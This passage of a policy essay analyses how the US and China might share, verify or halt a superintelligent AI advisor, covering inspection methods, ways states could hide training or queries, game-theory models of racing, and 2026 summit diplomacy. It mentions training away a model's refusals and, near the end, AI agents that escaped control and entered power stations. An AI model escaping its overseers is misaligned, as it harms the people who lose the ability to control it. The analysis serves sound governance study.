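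If the owner let its rival ask the advisor about weapons, it would be helping to arm a possible enemy. If it blocked those questions, the rival would not get the answers it most feared the owner would have. The right to consult the advisor might reassure a country that mainly worried about falling behind in medicine or industry, but it would do little for one that feared a disarming strike.

### Asking together

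Under joint questioning, both governments would have to approve each question, and both would see the answer. Neither could use the advisor to get ahead, so the balance of power would stay roughly the same. The Baruch Plan proposed international control of dangerous atomic plants with a similar aim.

The owner could not easily give its rival worse answers, since both countries would read the same answers. But the owner might have trained the advisor to give false answers that only its own experts would recognise as false. The two countries could reduce this risk by training the advisor together, but then each would learn the other's methods and could use them to build a private advisor.

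Either side could veto questions about weapons, so sharing the advisor would do little to arm a hostile state. But each might also veto useful research that would help the other more. For example, a country worried about its food supply might ask about crops, and its rival might veto the question. If the vetoes became too frustrating, both would be tempted to build their own advisors.

Joint questioning removes the rival's reason to attack only if no other copy of the advisor exists. If the owner has another copy, it can ask its most important questions privately and use the joint sessions to appear cooperative. The rival might then be worse off than with no agreement, because it would have relaxed its own efforts while the owner gained a lead.

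### Giving the rival a copy

Handing over the weights is the only one of these arrangements that the owner cannot reverse. Once the rival has a working copy and enough chips, it doesn't have to trust the owner's later intentions. It also no longer has a reason to attack out of fear, just as if it had stolen the copy. Both sides could still ask questions in secret, but neither would have an advisor that the other lacked.

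The rival might suspect that the owner had hidden a flaw in the copy. It could test the model for months and retrain it, but might never be certain that it had found every flaw. As with a stolen copy, the rival would also need the owner's next version, or its fear of the owner would return.

A copy would also arm the rival more than any other form of sharing would. The rival could train away the model's refusals, so an owner that gave away the weights could not guarantee that the advisor would never help threaten anyone. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and a superintelligent advisor could presumably do much more. Mueller warns that sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. A copy would calm a state that wanted war only because it feared decline,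 but a state that wanted Taiwan, for example, would still want it and would be better armed.

If Washington and Beijing both had the advisor, countries outside the deal, such as Japan or India, could fear both of them. Thieves would also have two places to steal it from.

Timing is also a problem, because the rival is most tempted to attack before training ends, when the owner can only promise to share the finished advisor. The owner could instead hand over a copy of the unfinished model every month. If the owner stopped, the rival would notice when the next copy didn't arrive, and it would already have a version no more than two months old. The rival would be somewhat behind, but it could build on that version.

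An owner may see little reason to be this generous. If it means to exploit its lead, it faces the same payoffs as the secret builder in the first section (9.5 without an attack and 4 with one), so sharing is better for it only if it thinks an attack is more than 82 percent likely. If its loss from war were 4 instead of 1, that threshold would fall to 53 percent.

Sharing would be easier for a peaceful owner. An owner that would be content with half the prize gets 5 if nobody attacks, whether or not it shares, so it gives up nothing by sharing and avoids the risk of war. If each kind of owner sees a 50 percent chance of attack after refusing to share, the peaceful one expects 4.5 from refusing and prefers to share, while the aggressive one expects 6.75 and refuses. An offer to hand over a copy can therefore be good evidence of peaceful intentions, unlike money spent in advance. A refusal is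 much weaker evidence of aggression, because a peaceful owner might also refuse if it feared what the rival would do with the copy.

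## Verifying what a rival has and how it is used

Sharing an advisor or promising restraint reassures a rival only if the rival can check what the owner has and how the owner uses it. Arms control treaties depend on such checks, known as verification. An advisor is harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count, because it is a file and the danger comes from the questions people ask it.

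Two studies from July 2025 examine how states could verify agreements on AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concentrate on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) compare different kinds of agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, because members of a joint institution can see what it does. States cannot yet verify rules about what computations run in each other's data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would be hard to verify even then.

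### Three things to prove

An owner might have to prove that its declared systems match its descriptions, that it has no undeclared ones, and that nobody is secretly questioning an advisor it has agreed to share. Each is harder to prove than the one before. As Harack and colleagues point out, a state can prove that it has an ability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one takes many kinds of evidence and still leaves some doubt.

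Baker and colleagues list four ways a developer could cheat on a rule about large AI projects. It could lie about a declared project, describe the project honestly and hope nobody notices that it breaks the rules, use a declared data centre for undeclared work, or build a secret data centre. A sensible cheat would pick the method least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch the first three 95 percent of the time but a secret data centre only 30 percent of the time, the chance of catching a cheat is about 30 percent. A second, independent way of detecting secret data centres that finds half of them would raise that chance to 65 percent, while better checks on declared projects would not raise it.

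### The main methods

The table shows what the main methods could do, based mostly on the assessments by Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it could catch | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Chips diverted to a secret data centre | Secret chip factories, small diversions | Fairly simple for new chips, harder for those already sold |
| Data-centre inspection | Large undeclared sites, hidden rooms | What the chips are computing, well-hidden or scattered sites | Mostly available now |
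| Checks on declared training runs | False accounts of how a developer trained a model | Small undeclared runs, skilful forgeries | Needs more research and new equipment |
| Devices built into chips | Almost any forbidden use of those chips | Chips that lack the devices or that someone has hacked | Limited versions exist, but secure ones may take years |
| Intelligence | Secret sites and projects | Small, well-guarded projects | Available now |
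| Whistleblowers | Violations that many people know about | Violations by a few loyal people | Could start quickly |

To count chips, inspectors would follow a random sample from the factory to the scrapyard, checking that each chip is where its owner says it is. Suppose a country declares a million chips but has moved 32,000 of them to a secret site. Because the diversion is so large, inspectors who ask to see 100 chips chosen at random have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing.

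Analysts can search satellite images for large buildings, power lines and waste heat. Inspectors can then visit suspicious sites and compare declared ones with their building plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants. A government could hide a data centre underground or underwater, but it would need specialist builders, any of whom might reveal it. It could also split training among many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that this will reduce efficiency only slightly.

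To check a declared training run, inspectors would need the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. They would repeat randomly chosen short segments of the run on chips they trust and check whether the results were roughly the same. If a developer had faked 5 percent of the run, repeating 60 segments would give a 95 percent chance of including a faked one. But a developer might design data or code to make a faked run look real, and researchers do not yet have a complete defence against this.

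Inspectors would also need to know whether the declared work explains everything the chips did. They could attach power meters or network taps, which record samples of the data passing between chips. If a site could have performed 10<sup>26</sup> operations but its owner declares only 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the owner has to explain the rest. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install such devices in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the best network taps would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips, and precise monitoring might take millions of devices.

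A device inside the chip could keep a more exact record. Many chips already have secure boot, which is meant to let them run only approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of every model the chip trains or runs. In a stricter version, the chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. But these features have a poor security record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. A government would also have to trust chips that its rival may have designed. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

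Spies and whistleblowers depend less on new technology. A whistleblower programme could offer rewards and anonymity, and give staff regular private meetings with inspectors so that their government could not easily silence them. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent, compared with 10 percent for ten people. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

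### Finding a training run

A treaty might require states to declare every training run above a certain number of operations, for example 10<sup>26</sup>. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision often used for training. Developers commonly get about 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Over 90 days, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so completing a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time takes about 32,000 chips.

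A site that size would be hard to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a town. But the number of chips needed depends on their speed and the time available. With chips two and a half times as fast, 13,000 would be enough, and a cheat willing to take a year could use about 8,000 of the older chips.

A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations would already miss some important models. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek is an example of a developer that competes well with Western rivals despite American limits on chip exports. Outsiders generally estimate that DeepSeek trained its models with well under 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

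Lowering the limit would help for a while. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 3,200 chips for 90 days, still within the range that Baker's team thinks states could learn to monitor. But a lower limit covers more companies and more harmless projects, and better algorithms will eventually let developers train equally capable models without reaching it. If algorithms cut the computing needed for a given model to a fifth each year, a model that takes 32,000 chips this year will take 6,400 next year and fewer than 1,300 the year after. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can permanently stop a state from gaining a given ability. They would use it to watch the most advanced projects, so that other countries have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

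Chip counts would still be useful, because developers need chips to train or run any model, and Harack and colleagues find chips easier to control than data or algorithms. A country's total stock of chips gives some idea of how quickly it can improve its models, even if no single training run stands out. But a limit on training is a rough substitute for a limit on what models can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a training limit because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to define dangerous development more directly. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, that a model can gain new abilities without further training if its owner lets it reason for longer before answering. A treaty could limit models' test scores instead, but then inspectors would need access to the models.

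### Catching a secret question

Using a finished advisor takes far less computing than training it. Suppose officials want 1,000 long answers a day from a model that needs 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If each answer takes 100,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, the total is 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a day. Even if the chips work at a tenth of the efficiency they had in training, about 60 would be enough, which is less than a five-hundredth of the number in the training example. They would fit in an ordinary server room.

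The methods that work well against secret training are much less likely to detect such a small operation. If 60 chips are missing from a declared million, a random check of 100 chips has a 0.6 percent chance of revealing that. Inspectors would have to check almost 50,000 to have a 95 percent chance. The owner could also leave the chips in a declared data centre. If power meters at a site with 32,000 chips are accurate to within 1 percent, inspectors relying on them could miss the work of 320 chips. Only a few officials and technicians would have to know about the operation. A question that needed tens of thousands of chips for weeks would be easier to notice, but many dangerous questions might need far fewer.

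Baker and colleagues think network taps and devices built into chips might verify small-scale use. Engineers could encrypt the advisor's weights so that only monitored chips could run them. Inspectors would then know about every question anyone asked the advisor, unless someone had kept an unencrypted copy. An owner cannot prove it has deleted every copy of a file, so the scheme works best if the two states agree to it before training begins.

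The two states could also train the advisor in what Harack and colleagues call a neutral, mutually verified data centre. They would build it together, preferably in a third country, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might keep the right to wipe the computers in an emergency. Harack's team proposes the site mainly for verification tests, but suggests it could also train and run AI models. A government that keeps many of its chips there would lose them if it abandoned the agreement, as with the hostage chips that Patell and Guest propose.

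If the weights never left the neutral site, neither state could question the shared advisor in secret. To consult an advisor secretly, a state would need to have trained another one elsewhere, and a training run is harder to hide than a question. But someone might still steal the weights, and some of the site's security problems have no publicly known solution. A state that already has an advisor could not offer the same assurance, because it could put one copy at the neutral site and keep another.

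### When openness creates danger

Inspectors may learn things that have nothing to do with the treaty. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the information a state must reveal to show that it is complying may also help an enemy attack it. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him.

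A list of data centres could help an inspector find undeclared chips or help a general choose targets. Under MAIM, the sabotage standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, rivals would need to know which sites to disrupt. A state that feared a first strike would want to hide the same information. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But each could retaliate if the other attacked those bases. Data centres can't be used to retaliate, so a state would have to rely on its other forces to deter an attack on them. Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces could put some of their chips in sealed, monitored containers and move them to secret locations. Inspectors could then check what the chips did without knowing where they were.

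Inspectors could steal a model's weights or learn how its developer trained it, but cryptography offers some protection. The developer's computers can produce a short code, called a commitment, from each file they use. The code does not reveal the file, but nobody can later swap in a different file unnoticed. The developer then takes the real files to a neutral data centre. There, a program examined by both sides checks them against the codes, tests whether they follow the rules, and releases only the result. Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which protects data in a similar way while a program runs. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on private computing.

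If inspectors receive only one yes-or-no answer a day, they would need about 22 billion years to extract a one-terabyte file of weights. But a single answer could still reveal a military secret, such as whether a government has trained its model on submarine recordings. Both sides would therefore have to approve the questions as well as limit the length of the answers.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley is less sure, because better AI also helps inspectors spy. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially to an analyst who combined them with satellite pictures and job advertisements. The inspected state might respond by sharing less, which would make its rival more suspicious and more insistent on access.

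Even with better instruments, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two governments failed to agree on a complete ban, and their treaty of that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection. Opponents of a ban also argued that a cheat could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity, which was physically possible but difficult, and might have left other traces. Opponents of an AI treaty could always find a similar loophole, and the possibility of cheating with 60 chips in a server room would be a good one.

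### The dead zone and the cartel

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls into this zone if its military and civilian versions look alike and are both used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Outsiders then have to look so closely to tell whether a state is cheating that they learn too much about everything else.

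Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about the host country's tanks or aircraft, so states could accept an intrusive agency like the IAEA. But inspectors at an AI company might see products, military projects and trade secrets on the same computers. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are fundamentally flawed.

An advisor is an extreme case of this problem because its civilian and military uses differ only in the questions it is asked. To tell those uses apart, inspectors would have to read a government's most sensitive questions.

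Vaynman and Volpe propose making military uses of AI easier to recognise instead of trying to control AI itself. They point out that in the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the superpowers had moved the missiles into hardened silos in remote places to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could easily tell the two apart. Today's governments could deliberately create such differences by requiring military AI to carry a digital watermark, use special chips or run on isolated networks.

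The leading states and companies would set these rules together in what Vaynman and Volpe call an "AI cartel". Members would inspect each other and refuse to supply advanced military AI to countries that ignored the rules. A similar club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, restricts exports of nuclear technology. Companies might join to keep their government customers, or because exclusion would cost them too much. American chemical companies accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because they stood to lose up to $600 million a year if the treaty's members shut them out of regulated markets.

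The cartel could make AI-guided missiles or drones easier to count, including those an advisor had helped design. It would do much less to track the advisor itself, because a government with a watermarked military model and an unmarked civilian one could ask the civilian one about weapons. The cartel would also reassure only its members, and countries outside it might have more to fear from an advisor the members shared.

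Vaynman and Volpe also set conditions for the cartel that a frightened rival would probably think are unmet. It must be impossible to keep a secret lead for long, and cheating must not bring a very large advantage. In particular, the first state to build AGI must not be able to eliminate its adversaries. Vaynman and Volpe expect the leading powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, which would satisfy these conditions. But leaders who believe the first advisor will decide who dominates the world will not trust the cartel.

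Vaynman and Volpe assume that inspectors would probably have to see the algorithms and training data, but the work by Baker's and Harack's teams suggests that, with commitments and a neutral data centre, inspectors might need to see only a test result. Large training runs may therefore leave the dead zone once engineers have built and tested the equipment. Secret use of a finished advisor will probably remain there much longer because it requires so few chips.

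### Warning instead of limits

Verification can prevent a war even if it misses some secret projects. In the first section's worked example, under the harsher assumption about later bargaining, a state attacks if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will get an advisor. Suppose it thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the rival is secretly training one. In 100 such cases, there are 25 secret projects. If inspectors catch 40 percent of these and never raise a false alarm, they find 10. They find nothing in the other 90 cases, but 15 of those contain a project they missed, which is exactly one in six. If the inspectors are any better than this, the state waits whenever they find nothing. It then attacks in about 10 of the 100 cases, whereas without inspections it would attack in all of them.

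The more suspicious a state is, the better inspectors must be to reassure it. If it starts out seeing a 50 percent chance that its rival has a secret project, inspectors must be able to catch more than 80 percent of such projects. They might be able to do that for large training runs. A private copy of a shared advisor may be much harder to find. If checks would reveal a copy only one time in ten, a check that finds nothing lowers an initial suspicion of 25 percent only to 23 percent.

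Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to announce large training runs in advance and let monitors follow them, without limiting how powerful the models could be. Both sides would give up less than under a cap, and surprises would be less likely. In the earlier sabotage example, spies needed two months to discover a training run, which left three months to act before it ended. If the owner announced the run two months before it began, the rival would have seven months to negotiate, speed up its own project or protect its nuclear forces.

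The rival could also use the extra time to prepare sabotage or a missile strike, and in the racing models better information can make a close race more reckless. A leader would therefore want something in return for its announcement, such as equally early warning of the rival's projects or a promise not to interfere. Monitors would also need to work quickly. As Daley puts it, the agreement provides "information, not a warning" if they discover a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model.

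Daley admits that a state expecting a permanent advantage would have little reason to warn its rival. So the agreement is easiest to reach when neither side thinks the first advisor will give its owner a permanent advantage, but then neither has much reason to attack. The agreement could do the most good when leaders are unsure both who is ahead and how much the lead matters. Each might then accept some monitoring to avoid being surprised.

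Governments could test verification methods before they agree on any rules. An international group of scientists spent two decades working on ways to detect nuclear tests, and negotiators later used its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. AI is moving too fast for governments to take that long. Harack and colleagues estimate that full monitoring of AI development and use would take at least a year to prepare, and perhaps a few. A government that waits for a crisis to begin preparing will have to rely on satellites, spies and whatever employees are willing to report.

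## Whether Washington and Beijing would agree to stop

Inspectors can help two governments keep an agreement to stop building a superintelligent advisor, but both governments must first want an agreement. The United States and China might both prefer stopping to racing each other and still fail to agree, because each would most like to keep racing while the other stops, and win. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Root models the choice between cooperation and sabotage as one. In a trust dilemma, by contrast, each would gladly stop if it were sure that the other had stopped too.

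### One race, two games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a model that can produce either game. Two countries simultaneously choose between a normal pace and a faster one with fewer precautions, and the model assumes that one of them will build AGI. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*. If either country chooses the faster pace, both also lose *c*, which represents accidents, misuse and the danger of war. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win, while a country that keeps the normal pace when its rival speeds up has a lower probability of winning, *x*.

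Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25 percent. The tables give the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. In the first table, *c* is 10.

| *c* = 10 | China: normal pace | China: faster |
|---|---|---|
| United States: normal pace | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| United States: faster | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If China keeps to the normal pace, the United States gets 70 by hurrying and 60 by not hurrying. If China hurries, the United States gets 50 by hurrying too and 30 by not hurrying. The United States therefore hurries whatever China does. China reasons the same way, so both end up with 50 instead of 60. The second table differs only in the shared loss.

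| *c* = 30 | China: normal pace | China: faster |
|---|---|---|
| United States: normal pace | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| United States: faster | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

If China keeps to the normal pace, the United States now does better by doing the same (60) than by hurrying (50). It should hurry only if it expects China to. This is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

By hurrying against a steady rival, a country raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, and winning instead of losing is worth *A* − *B*. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

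(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is 20 in both tables. The report's title suggests a firmer conclusion than the model supports, since the model gives a trust dilemma whenever the danger is large enough. But Abraham and colleagues expect governments to keep racing until both recognise how large the danger is and have some way to coordinate.

In this model, someone always builds AGI, even if both countries keep to the normal pace. They would find it harder to agree to a halt than to that pace, because a halt would also mean giving up what they expect to gain from a careful race.

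In a second version, the countries choose again every year until AGI arrives. Suppose a year without AGI is worth 3 to each country if both keep to the normal pace, 2 if both hurry, and 5 to a country that hurries alone, and that once one country hurries, both hurry from then on. With *c* = 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI each year, keeping to the normal pace is worth 87 and cheating about 73. With a 50 percent chance, cheating is slightly better (63.5 against 63), because AGI will probably arrive before the punishment does the cheat much harm. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI is far away, but governments feel the least need for one then.

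### Why winning might not be worth having

According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), people who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. The paper argues that if both beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the winner.

China would have good reason to see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and might attack it. If the project succeeded, the United States would own a machine able to defeat any army, and losing control of it would be a disaster. Such a large advantage would probably require very sudden progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the machine. Even if the United States kept control of it, the few people in charge would have enough power to end American democracy.

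Katzke and Futerman therefore value a mutual halt at 10 for each side, racing alone at 2, a race between the two at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. (Their printed table matches their argument only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do so, so they think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. Verification would have to be more reliable if winning the race were less bad. In the second table above, which is also a trust dilemma, a country would need to be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back.

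In another example, the United States is about to build superintelligence, with a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China builds one instead, which the United States considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. A treaty that cut the 20 percent chance to 5 percent would reverse that decision, even if neither country put humanity's interests above its own.

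The argument has two weak points. Fearon's work suggests that nuclear powers are unlikely to attack each other over AI, which would make racing alone less dangerous than Katzke and Futerman assume. But Fearon also doubts that the winner could dominate a nuclear rival, which would make winning less valuable. The danger to democracy may also fail to deter the people who decide, because a president or party leader who expected to control the AI might see that power as a benefit.

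### How bad a disaster has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a moratorium would serve a country's own interests. In their model, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W*, and a disaster −*C*. If a country races and wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. A country that pauses avoids this risk but is slower.

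Take two equally capable countries, with everything going to the winner (*W* = 1) and little doubt about how to build the machine. If both pause, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, but 15 percent of those victories end in disaster. It expects about 0.695 − 0.123*C*, which is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 1.6. In general, a country whose rival is pausing should pause too if

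*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*<sup>−(1 − *s*)/*σ*</sup>) × *P* − 1.

Here *s* is the racer's level of safety (0.85), *σ* is the technical uncertainty (0.1 in the example), *e* is Euler's number (about 2.718), and *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause.

A country that pauses while its rival races wins only 18 percent of the time, and pausing then makes sense only if *C* is above about 8.9. Above that level, each country pauses whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and below 1.6 they race.

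A *C* of 1.6 means that the drop from defeat to disaster is 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. A government that considers foreign domination as bad as extinction has a *C* of zero, and races. Making defeat less bad helps, because with *W* = 0.7 the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

The country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. Once *C* is above about 1.4, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses, so it pauses only if *C* is above about 3.6. When *C* is between those values, Roussel and colleagues predict "Subversion", in which a careful leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

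A pause in this model removes all the risk, and one country still wins, so it is closer to a very careful race than to a permanent ban. No government can be sure that a real pause would make the technology safe.

Roussel and colleagues think people are coming to see a disaster as more harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Much of this evidence comes from scientists and the American public, though it also includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Public alarm can influence leaders, but it does not show how they would weigh a disaster against defeat by a rival.

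### When one side's racing persuades the other

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise it. At first, racing alone is worth 4 to a country, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, then that of racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else.

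With the revised numbers, a country that is sure its rival will hold back neither gains nor loses by racing. If the rival races, however, the country gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Any doubt about the rival therefore makes racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to bring further benefits, such as shared safety research, which would make mutual restraint more valuable. If those benefits raised its value from 3 to 4, a country would hold back as long as it was more than 50 percent confident that its rival would do the same.

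They also object to treating the rival's choice as fixed. An American sprint might convince Beijing that it needs one too, or that no agreement is possible, even if Beijing had been willing to make one. In 2025 they did not think a true race had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between laboratories, and anyone could download many of the leading models. Politicians could therefore start a race by declaring that one was already under way.

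How strong this influence has to be depends on the game. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that China keeps to the normal pace if the United States hurries. American restraint is then the better choice only if it raises that chance above 80 percent in the first table, or above 48 percent in the second. China would also have to see the restraint before making its own choice, which is difficult if the work is secret.

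### Winning or a safe draw

All these writers agree that it is worse for both countries to race than for both to stop. They disagree about whether a country would rather win by racing alone or have both stop. Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a fifth of the value of both stopping, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum value the two equally. For Abraham's and Roussel's teams, the answer depends on how bad a disaster would be.

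An agreement to stop fails if even one government would rather win the race than have both sides stop. The other might want to stop, but it would expect its rival to race and so would race too. Each government therefore has to know which outcome the other prefers, and each has reason to misrepresent its own preference.

An advisor that only answers questions would be easier to keep under control, so racing to build one would be less dangerous. In the RAND example, lowering *c* from 30 to 10 turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, so a safer machine could make it harder to agree to stop. But victory might also be worth less, because people have to turn the advisor's ideas into weapons and industry, which gives the loser time to respond. With *c* = 10, the game becomes a trust dilemma again if the gap between winning and losing falls from 80 to below 40. This is an inference from a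 model of AGI, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

### What the governments agreed in September

China announced talks on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but the United States did not issue a similar statement at first, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Officials held the first session in September during trade negotiations in the United States, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

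Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September both governments described what they had agreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet next by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same two commitments but refers throughout to artificial intelligence instead of "super intelligence".

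The dialogue's American name is misleading because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. The dialogue therefore covers ordinary models too, not only machines far better than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's state news agency did not adopt it, and its November report on the next summit uses the term only when summarizing Trump's remarks.

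China's foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government promised to limit or slow AI development.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

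Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's report, reprinted in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

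The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement, that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's report does not mention this agreement. Such a rule would not restrict a superintelligent advisor, because people already make all the decisions when a machine only gives advice.

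Neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's account mentions a separate meeting of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the November round as planned.

The United States fairly clearly opposes slowing down. In September, Trump was already reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad.

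China's position is less clear. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Xi's language in Shenzhen was more cautious than Trump's, but he did not offer to slow Chinese development.

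These statements do not fit well with Roussel's model, in which the leader should be more willing to pause than the laggard. The American government may think a disaster is unlikely, or that defeat by China would be almost as bad. China could gain from rules that slowed the leader, so its calls for coordination are weak evidence that it would stop if it were ahead. Public statements are also part of the bargaining, and a government that wanted a halt might not say so before the other side made an offer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

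### What an incident channel can do

A direct line between the governments could prevent a war that begins with a mistake. If AI agents escaped control, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, and got into Chinese power stations, Beijing might think the United States was preparing to strike.

In the earlier first-strike example, a state attacks if it sees more than a 25 percent chance that its rival is about to. Suppose Beijing finds the agents and puts the chance of an American attack at 30 percent. Washington then calls to explain that a company has lost control of them. If an innocent American government would make that call 90 percent of the time, and one planning an attack would fake it half the time, the chance falls to 19 percent and Beijing waits. If an attacker would always fake the call, the chance rises to 32 percent. The message therefore has to include something an attacker would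 not want to give away, such as instructions for shutting the agents down.

Silence on a channel could be worse than having no channel. With the first set of numbers, Beijing's estimate rises to 68 percent if Washington does not call, although Washington may be silent only because the company has not told it yet. A channel also doesn't help if the other side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

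Two days before the Shenzhen summit, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would qualify for an alert. The planned military memorandum may matter as much in a crisis, because soldiers would have to interpret the warning signs, perhaps within minutes.

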